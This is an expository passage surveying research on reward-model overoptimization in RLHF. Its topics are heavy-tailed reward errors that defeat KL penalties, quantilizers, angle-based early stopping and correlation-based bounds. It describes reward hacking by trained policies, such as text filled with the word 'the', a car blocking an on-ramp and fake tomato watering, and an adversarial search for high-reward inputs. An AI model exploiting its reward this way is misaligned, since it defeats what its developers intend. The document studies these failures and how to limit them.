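Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design on a larger scale to see whether real reward models follow this pattern. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the targets had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so the larger ones had more prompts and covered more kinds of question. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192.

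For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. This compares targets fairly because it uses each curve's own peak, so no shared limit on the optimizer can favour one of them. A developer without a gold model can't use this method, because finding the peak requires the gold reward.

The peaks rose very slowly with the amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation among ten datasets, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M accounted for 99.0%. We can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M using the smallest model's results, because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range, and its square root is nearly a straight line there. For the two larger models, √(ln M) was a better fit than ln M by a small but statistically significant margin.

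The pattern also held with noisy labels. The team sampled preferences with probabilities that depended on the gold scores, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The fits became slightly looser, at between 94.7% and 96.3%. Exponential tilting gave almost the same figures as best-of-n throughout. The gold scores for individual prompts were not quite normally distributed, so the pattern does not seem to require exact normality.

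The experiment is better evidence for the shape of the relation between data and gold reward than for the bound itself. Best-of-n with 8,192 drafts has a KL budget of 8.0 nats. If p were 1, that budget would be the tighter limit for any dataset of more than about 1,500 comparisons, and the ceiling would stop rising there, but the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000. Real reward models may stay well below the ceiling, or p may be small, though it would have to be below about 0.005 for the data to be the tighter limit throughout. That is conceivable when the comparisons concern a thousand unrelated prompts. The fitted lines can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because their slope and intercept were free.

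The gold reward again came from a model, and nobody trained a policy. Best-of-n and tilting used the same pool of 8,192 base-policy answers per prompt, so neither could go much beyond 9 nats of KL divergence from the base policy or produce an answer outside the pool. PPO does not have these limits. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

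## Heavy-tailed reward errors under a KL penalty

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty did no more for the gold reward than stopping early would have. Many developers expect more from it because they reason that a policy close to a well-behaved base model can't do much harm, even if the target is badly wrong in places. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso analyze this reasoning mathematically and find that it can hold for some targets but fails completely for others, depending on how common very large errors are.

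Wahi's bound on the average error applies only when the errors fall within a known range, and many learned reward models have no fixed limit on their scores.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare high values lie. The tail is light if F̄(x), the chance of a score above x, falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than all of them. Formally, a tail is heavy when e^(tx) · F̄(x) grows without limit for every positive t. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy ones.

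Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. The average score is then 2. Only one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000, but those answers average 20,000. An optimizer now raises their share to 0.1% and scales down everything else in proportion. This adds 0.001 × 20,000, or about 20, to the average score, and the KL divergence is only

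0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats.

For comparison, if a reward error has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, exponential tilting raises the mean with the least KL divergence and produces another exponential distribution. Raising the mean to m this way takes m − 1 − ln m nats, so a mean of 11 requires at least 7.6 nats. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for several increases.

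| Rise in average score | Tail of 1/t², using scores above 10,000 | Tail of 1/t², using scores above 1,000,000 | Exponential tail, cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0049 | 0.00007 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.00015 | 17.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.52 | 0.020 | 1,992 |

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the same rise in average score requires less KL divergence if it comes from rarer, higher-scoring answers. An optimizer can always reduce the divergence further by producing more extreme answers less often, so no KL limit above zero bounds the average score.

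### What the theorems require

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. The proof assigns a total probability of c/t to scores above a threshold t, which raises the average by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)). Because a heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential, ln(1/F̄(t)) eventually stays below any positive multiple of t, however small, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

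Another theorem extends the result from score distributions to language models. It requires that adding a word to a text has no random side effects and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF.

If true utility has a light tail, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. For example, if true utility has a normal distribution under the base policy, no policy within 0.0105 nats of the base policy can raise its average by more than √(2 × 0.0105), or 0.145 standard deviations. The target's average score can still be arbitrarily high. The researchers use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which a policy gets an enormous score but no more true utility than the base policy had. This result doesn't assume that the target's errors are independent of true utility.

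A larger penalty coefficient does not help. For any coefficient λ and any score M, however high, some policy averages M at a KL divergence of ε. Its penalized score is M − λε, which therefore has no upper limit.

Optimizing the target under a KL penalty still raises true utility when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Independence is essential to this result. The target's score is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. Exact tilting multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). If V and X are independent under the base policy, the factor for X has no effect on the distribution of V, so tilting changes that distribution exactly as it would with a perfect target. As λ approaches zero, average utility rises towards its upper limit, or without bound if there is none. If V and X are normally distributed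 with standard deviations of 2 and 1, average utility rises by 4/λ, with a KL divergence of 2.5/λ² nats from the base policy.

The theorem's formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion lists it as a requirement. The statement also allows exponential errors, for which the average of exp(X/λ) is infinite when λ is small enough, so no best policy exists. The argument above needs errors with thinner tails than any exponential, such as normal errors.

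The researchers also considered an optimizer with no KL penalty, which keeps only answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. The contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors remained, so it is not specific to KL divergence.

| Optimizer | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit or penalty | The score has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the base policy | Some policies reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero |
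| KL limit | True utility has a light tail under the base policy | Average utility can change only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero with the KL divergence |
| KL penalty with a coefficient approaching zero | V and X are independent and have light tails; V has no upper limit; U is continuous | Average utility rises without limit |
| Rising threshold | V and X are independent; X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail; V has a finite mean and a much thinner tail than X | Average utility returns to its base level |
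| Rising threshold | V and X are independent; X has a thinner tail than any exponential; V has a finite mean and no upper limit | Average utility rises without limit |

### From existing policies to trained ones

The result for heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. The researchers think that, with a fixed penalty coefficient, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without bound, in which case true utility may grow too.

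They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on KL divergence, or with a coefficient that developers adjust to hold the divergence near a chosen value. They imagine a system that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the target, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits supply nearly all the score, the system loses little by letting its ordinary answers get worse, and it can use the KL divergence this frees up for more extreme exploits. This argument is plausible but not a proof.

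Two small experiments illustrate the theory. In one, the researchers drew artificial values of V and X and applied best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. The standard deviation was 2 for V and 1 for X, so the target correlated with true utility at 0.89 whatever the shape of the tails. (They also tried a heavy-tailed error distribution with infinite variance, and optimization never worked with it.) When the errors were normal, utility rose throughout. When the errors had heavy tails, utility rose and then fell, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 draws. Only the shape of the distributions differed between these runs, so they support a claim about the target. A developer who used best-of-16 with the heavy-tailed target would see utility rise but would not see it fall.

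In the other experiment, the researchers used PPO to train a language model with 1 billion parameters. A reward model stood in for true utility, and they added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later its answers were mostly that word, and the target's score passed one billion.

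Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, as the researchers acknowledge. Clipping changes the target but not the KL limit, so any improvement would come from the change in target. It can also introduce errors. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions about selection without a KL limit. They examined how well the target correlates with the true goal among the top-scoring fraction of options. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to zero and further optimization is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further optimization does harm.

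They explain the strong form by how far options overshoot a threshold. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x³, the threshold is 10, and true values lie between 0 and 1. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and one worth 0 needs at least 10. Under this power law, errors above a given level exceed it by half that level on average, so a passing option overshoots by 4.5 on average if it is worth 1 and by 5 if it is worth 0. Among options that pass, the worthless ones therefore tend to have higher scores. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for both, which produces the weak form.

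When the goal and the errors are both normal, the correlation among top scorers also falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the true goal keeps rising. The outcome depends on how the two tails compare. If the true goal has a power-law tail thicker than the error's, the correlation approaches 1, even though the error's tail is heavy.

An ordinary correlation can't distinguish heavy-tailed errors from light-tailed ones. If a target correlates with the goal at 0.99 and its errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. If the errors are normal, their formula implies that the target stays informative down to about the top one in 50 billion. The rule of thumb is rough. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, it would have put the cutoff at the top one in 256, but harm began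 only at around one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539. The errors appeared to have a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces such tails, but they present the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence about deployed systems.

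### When errors depend on the true goal

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A reward model that overrates flattery makes its largest errors on flattering answers, which may also be worse than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso concede that real errors probably violate independence, and that their positive results are false under the obvious weaker versions of the assumption.

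The paper's counterexample has only light tails, and its errors average zero at every level of true utility, V. V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always comes from an answer in that range with a large error, so selecting for the score stops producing excellent answers. The paper gives 0 as the limit of average utility as the selection threshold rises. With these distributions the limit is actually 1, because answers near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. Either way, average utility stops rising, whereas it would rise without limit if the error were independent of V.

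Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. For a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point on a high threshold brings about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

extra points of the true goal. They prove this for a greater than b, in which case the rate is always positive. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation among top scorers fades. The rate can be negative only if the errors vary more than the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value.

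A negative rate would be easy to detect because the target would also correlate negatively with the goal in ordinary samples. Jointly normal errors therefore can't explain the rise and fall of the 2022 curves any better than independent noise.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* explains those curves by elimination. If open reward models have light tails, and light-tailed errors that are independent of utility don't cause overoptimization, then the overoptimization seen in 2022 probably came from dependence between error and utility. The paper mentions two alternatives. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's models might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

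Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the true goal. In the independent case, the goal falls back to its base average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. The decline is faster when the error has a thinner power-law tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a setting where the goal has no minimum. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tail is thickest where the goal is worst, and optimization makes the goal worse without limit.

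### Tails in real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. It used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words). It also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

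They judged the tails using quantile plots and the Hill estimator. A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with those expected from a normal or exponential distribution. The Hill estimator uses the largest scores to estimate how slowly the tail falls, and should settle at a stable value if the tail is heavy.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the text from Llama both looked roughly normal. The Hill estimate for Starling's scores on that text did not settle. Starling's scores on random tokens had a thicker tail than a normal distribution, but they were harder to interpret because the exponential plot was compatible with either a light or a heavy tail.

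But sampling can't reveal very rare answers. In the example with a tail of 1/t², the useful answers appeared once in 100 million, so 16,000 samples would almost certainly contain none. A pure power law would still be visible in the more common scores, but a reward model with normal-looking scores and a few very rare exploits would pass the test.

For this reason, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding inputs that break a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24 with Starling, compared with an average of about −0.33 for ordinary text from Llama. But the chat model would almost never write it, because the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and would gain only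 about 0.026 in average reward. At the same divergence, a policy could gain far more by restricting itself to roughly the best one in 630,000 of the base model's answers.

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a threat for these two models, but they don't rule it out. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the score, not of the error, and in unusual cases the score can be light-tailed because heavy tails in utility and error cancel out. A model that accepts inputs of limited length has a highest possible score, so its scores can't have a truly heavy tail, but they could still follow a heavy-tailed curve far enough to do damage.

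The Starling reward model gave clearer signs of a light tail on text from Llama than on random tokens, so the tail depends on the base policy as well as the target. It can also vary between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate it separately for each prompt and choose more cautiously among drafts when the tail is heavy. Because their rewards lie between 0 and 1, they use "heavy" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. They argue that best-of-n is then more likely to pick an answer whose score is too high.

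The tail also depends on the scale of the scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They trained a small reward model on preference data and made its tail heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to a power and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004, but the ranking of the answers stays the same.

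They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty, using a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With powers of 6, 8 and 10, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Best-of-n would have chosen the same drafts with or without the transformation, so the heavier tail affects only optimizers that respond to the size of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues also report heavier tails in the untransformed scores of a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a policy to attack it and fed the policy's tokens directly to the reward model, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew thicker than a normal distribution's, and the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. The result is a reason for caution about adversarial search, but it doesn't contradict the earlier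 measurements, because the scores came from a policy already in training, while the theorems concern the tail under the base policy. A tail can also be thicker than normal without being heavy.

### How much credit the penalty deserves

RLHF often works well even though every reward model has errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation. If the errors have heavy tails, the penalty still permits disastrous policies, so a good result must depend on training not finding them. If the errors have light tails, the penalty can work, but partly because the tails are light. The guarantee for light tails also assumes that the errors are independent of true utility, which is probably not the case for real reward models.

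Developers can test some of these explanations separately. To test the target, they can change the tail while keeping the training method and KL setting the same, as in the experiment with "the". They can also run a stronger search on the same target to check whether the earlier search was too weak to find an exploit.

A penalty can also fail without any sign of heavy tails. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training policies with a 14-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The experimenters tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a stronger judge, the trained policies exploited the weaker judge in similar ways at every setting. The coefficient sets the penalty's weight but doesn't cap the KL distance, so a tighter limit on that distance might still have helped, but having a penalty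 was not enough to make the target safe.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes closer to separating the effects of target and limit because its experiments varied both. Policies were trained on an ordinary reward model and on a version fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, each with and without a KL penalty. The penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary reward model but worsened them with the cautious one. Someone who tested only one of these reward models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the penalty's value for the other.

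A KL penalty can do harm when training is already improving on the base policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where training had reduced the share of exploits among the outputs the target accepted. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of correct answers and exploits, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

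## Quantilizers, early stopping and divergence limits: what their guarantees say about the target

When a target's errors have heavy tails, a KL limit still permits policies with enormous scores and no gain in true reward. Researchers have proved stronger guarantees for some other limits, including an early-stopping rule, quantilizers, and a penalty based on a measure of distance other than KL. People can mistake a guarantee about a whole system for a guarantee about its target, so it matters which facts about the target each proof uses, and the proof for quantilizers uses none.

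### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system meant to win money on the stock market. If its objective leaves out the harm of a market crash, the highest-scoring plan may be to cause one. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs, in proportion to how often the base policy produces them.

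The guarantee concerns a cost c(x), which can stand for any harm as long as it is never negative. If the base policy produces output x with probability π₀(x), the quantilizer produces it with probability π₀(x)/q when x is in the top fraction, and zero when it is not. (An output at the cutoff gets something in between.) No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying by the cost and summing over all outputs gives

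Σ π(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(x) · c(x),

where π is the quantilizer's policy. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the bound is 0.1. For a cost of 1 per disaster, a base policy that causes one disaster in 1,000 attempts becomes a system that causes at most one in ten.

The target determines the ranking, but this bound doesn't depend on the target because the proof works for any ranking. The bound is 0.1 whether the target is excellent, useless, or ranks the most harmful outputs first. A developer who uses this proof to show that a system's expected cost is below 0.1 has learned something about q and the base policy, but nothing about the target.

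In the three-answer example, targets with very different costs satisfy the same bound. Cost here is the shortfall from the best true value, 0.9. The base policy's expected cost is 0.157, so the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/2 is 0.314. The actual cost is 0.006 with target B, 0.020 with target A, and 0.308 with a target that ranks the three answers in reverse order. Because q and the base policy are the same in all three cases, the differences in cost are evidence about the targets. For q below about 0.31, the bound exceeds 0.5, the cost of the worst answer, so it rules nothing out. At q = 0.02, the quantilizer always selects the worst answer with target A and the best with target B.

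Some other optimizers have the same guarantee. Suppose a system draws N outputs from the base policy and picks at random among the k highest-scoring ones. Each draw has at most a 1/k chance of selection, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely. Picking from the top 10 of 1,000 draws therefore has an expected harm of at most 100 times the base policy's, the same bound as best-of-100. A quantilizer differs in that it gets the highest average target score of any policy that obeys the limit of 1/q. It gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows, then moves down the ranking until no probability is left.

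A KL limit doesn't cap how many times more likely an output can become. In the heavy-tailed example, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats was enough to make a group of outputs 100,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution, but it can't make any output more than 100 times as likely.

Quantilizers' main weakness is that they inherit the base policy's risks. If the base policy imitates people, it will reproduce their mistakes and probably add some of its own. If it gets its best scores by occasionally doing something harmful, the quantilizer will do that more often. Developers also have to know the base policy's expected harm, which is hard to measure when it comes from rare disasters.

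Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster happens only if the system takes a certain action ten days in a row, and the base policy takes that action 10% of the time, independently each day. The base policy has a one in 10 billion chance of causing the disaster. A quantilizer that chooses separately each day with q = 0.1 may take the action every day. Choosing among complete ten-day plans would keep the probability to at most one in a billion, but this requires a target that can rank whole plans.

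### The angle between target and true reward

Early stopping can also come with a guarantee, but only if developers know something about the target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the target by its angle to the true reward.

They study policies that act repeatedly, moving from one state of an environment to another. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A policy is therefore a point in space, and a reward function is a direction in which total reward increases. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

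The angle is measured between the directions of the target and the true reward, after removing any component that doesn't affect how policies compare. It is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. If it is below 90°, moving straight in the target's direction also raises the true reward. But when training reaches the boundary of the feasible region, it has to continue along that boundary, which may lower the true reward while still raising the target's score.

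Suppose, for example, that the region is a rectangle from −1 to 1 horizontally and from −2 to 2 vertically, and training starts at the centre. The target's direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the true reward's is (0.96, −0.28), so the angle between them is about 53°. Training first moves straight in the target's direction, and the true reward rises by 0.6, the cosine of the angle, per unit of distance. After 1.25 units, training reaches the right-hand wall. It can then raise the target's score only by moving up the wall, where the score rises by 0.6 per unit but the true reward falls by 0.28.

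The true reward rises and then falls, even without any noise or change in the target. If the wall were further away, the rise would last longer. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the environment's constraints as well as on the target and the optimizer.

### When to stop, and what stopping costs

The stopping rule follows from the same geometry. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the target and the true reward, and φ the angle between the target and the direction in which training is moving. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is θ + φ away from the direction of movement. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when

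cos φ < sin θ.

For a target vector of length 1, cos φ is how much the target's score rises per unit of distance. Training should therefore stop when this rate drops below sin θ. For a longer vector, the threshold is sin θ times its length. In the example, sin θ is 0.8 and the rate falls from 1 before the wall to 0.6 along it, so the rule stops training at the wall.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, of all the policies along the training path, this one has the highest worst-case true reward. The result assumes that the target's score rises more and more slowly per unit of distance, as it does under steepest ascent. (The paper's pseudocode prints the comparison the wrong way round, but the formal result has it right.)

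Stopping can also lose true reward, because the actual case may not be the worst case. In the example, a true reward with direction (0, 1) is at the same angle to the target but on the other side, and it would keep rising along the wall.

| Point in training | Target's score | True reward with direction (0.96, −0.28) | True reward with direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the wall, where the rule stops | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
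| At the corner, without the rule | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

Stopping prevents a loss of 0.35 under one true reward and gives up a gain of 1.25 under the other. A developer who knows only the target and its angle can't tell which will happen.

In this guarantee, the angle is a property of the target, and the stopping rule is a limit on the optimizer. The rule keeps the true reward from falling at any angle below 90°, provided θ is correct, so avoiding a fall is not evidence that the target is good. With a worse target, training stops sooner. At 85°, for instance, the threshold is 0.996, so training stops at almost any wall unless it is already moving nearly parallel to it.

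Developers must also supply θ. If they underestimate it, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. If they overestimate it, training stops too early, but the true reward still doesn't fall. Estimating the angle directly requires some way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement.

The paper also gives a version of the rule that considers all policies, not just those along one training path. In the worst case, a policy's true reward is proportional to

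(distance along the target's direction) − tan θ · (distance at right angles to it).

Maximizing this expression gives the best worst-case policy. The penalty coefficient, tan θ, is 0.18 for a target at 10° and 1.73 for one at 60°, so the better target gets a much weaker penalty. Developers who compare two targets, each with its own recommended coefficient, are therefore also changing the limit on the optimizer.

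Karwowski's team tested how often the true reward falls in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated networks of up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and made ten targets by moving in steps from it towards the other. They then trained on each target with gradually weaker limits on optimization, using two methods to set the limits.

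The true reward fell below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which together produced 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how the team generated the rewards and environments, so it is not an estimate for targets that people design. The experiments can still be used to compare targets, because the environment and the range of optimization stayed the same while the target changed. Falls were less likely when the angle was small.

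The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the 80.7% of experiments that had no fall to prevent, stopping early could only reduce the true reward or leave it unchanged. The loss was smaller at small angles. The team knew each angle exactly because it had constructed both rewards, whereas real developers would have to use a cautious estimate.

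### A guarantee from correlation

Developers are more likely to know how well a target correlates with the true reward in a sample of ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. The target must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the target gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

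One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars join human drivers on a highway. The true goal is short commutes, and the target is average speed. The two correlate well in ordinary traffic. But optimization leads an autonomous car to stop on the on-ramp and block the cars behind it, which lets highway traffic move faster. The blocked cars never finish their commute, and the true reward falls sharply.

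Under this definition, overoptimization can occur without reward hacking. In the three-answer example, target A at a penalty coefficient of 1/100 was past its peak but still did better than the base policy.

The correlation also depends on the base policy. Target A's correlation with the true value is 0.88 under the original base policy but exactly zero under one that gives all three answers equally often, although A's scores are the same. A developer who reports r without naming the base policy has not fully described the target.

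Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to bound the loss from optimization. Their distance measure is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ(x) − μ₀(x))² / μ₀(x),

where μ(x) and μ₀(x) are the shares of time that the optimized policy and the base policy spend on each combination x of state and action. These shares are occupancy measures that sum to one.

To derive the bound, rescale the true reward Z and the target's score T so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The part of the target's score that the true reward does not account for is E = T − rZ. Its mean is 0, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². When the policy changes, the average of E changes by

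Σ E(x) · (μ(x) − μ₀(x)) = Σ [ √μ₀(x) · E(x) ] · [ (μ(x) − μ₀(x)) / √μ₀(x) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². It also equals the gain in the target's score minus r times the gain in true reward. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ ( target gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose one developer has a good target, with r = 0.9, and a loose limit that allows a divergence of 9. The target gain is 1.2, so the guaranteed true gain is (1.2 − 1.31)/0.9, or −0.12, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. Another developer has a mediocre target, with r = 0.5, but a tight limit of 0.1 and a target gain of 0.3. The guaranteed true gain is (0.3 − 0.274)/0.5, or +0.05. The worse target has the better guarantee because its optimizer has a tighter limit, as swapping the limits confirms.

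| Target | Divergence 0.1, target gain 0.3 | Divergence 9, target gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| r = 0.5 | +0.05 | −2.80 |

Within each column, the optimizer's divergence and the target gain are the same, and the better target has the better guarantee. The developers compared the top right cell with the bottom left one, so both the target and the limit differed.

A better guarantee doesn't imply a better result either, because a tight divergence limit rules out large gains as well as large losses. With a divergence of 0.1, no policy can raise the true reward by more than √0.1, or 0.32 standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and a divergence of 9, the same inequality allows a true gain of up to 2.79 standard deviations.

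For a fair comparison of targets, we can ask how large the guarantee could possibly be at a given divergence. It is at most

√χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r,

which is 0.63·√χ² for r = 0.9 and 0.27·√χ² for r = 0.5. (The paper's text describes the bound as decreasing in r, but this factor increases.) There is no promise that a policy with a positive guarantee exists. For every r between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

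The bound can still be informative. Applied to target A, with its correlation of 0.88, it gives these figures:

| KL penalty coefficient | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.36 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| 1/100 | 2.89 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| 1/300 | 43.4 | 0.402 | 0.429 |

Unlike A's average score, the guaranteed value drops sharply at 1/300. The divergence produces this warning, since r is the same in every row. To calculate the guaranteed value, though, a developer needs the correlation and the spread of true values under the base policy, and both require some measurements of the true reward.

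The bound also suggests training to maximize the target's score minus λ·√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the target's scores multiplied by √(1 − r²). If the standard deviation is 1, λ is 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.87 at r = 0.5. As with the angle, a better target gets a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

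### Limiting actions or limiting where they lead

The usual KL penalty in RLHF grows much more slowly than the chi-squared penalty when a policy favours outputs that were previously very rare. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy change with a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. But the chi-squared bound requires the scores to have finite variance, so it doesn't cover every heavy-tailed target.

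Second, the KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, not how much time the policies spend in each state. Small changes in action can therefore add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw et al. prove that penalizing divergence from a base policy's action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, for a broad class of divergences and any way of scaling them. Their counterexample relies on a good state from which the policy sometimes moves to a bad one and never returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that leaves the good state 1% of the time at each step splits its discounted time equally between the two states. Doubling the chance of leaving to 2% adds only 0.004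 nats of KL divergence per visit to the good state, but it raises the bad state's share of that time from 50% to 67%. If the target gives the bad state a higher score, the policy's score rises while its true reward falls.

The team compared the two kinds of limit in four simulated environments: the traffic and glucose simulations, a pandemic simulation whose target left out the political damage decisions could cause, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, a sprinkler could make every tomato look watered, and the target counted them as watered. The table shows the median true reward from five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

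| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Each row keeps the target and environment the same, so differences within a row come from the optimizer. In the glucose environment, training with the best KL penalty on actions did slightly worse than the base policy, and a developer might have concluded that the target was useless when the problem was the limit. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the same target gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training directly on the true reward.

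In the tomato environment, training on the true reward reached 8.54, while training on the flawed target with a chi-squared penalty reached 9.17. Even with a perfect target, the result depends on how well training finds a good policy.

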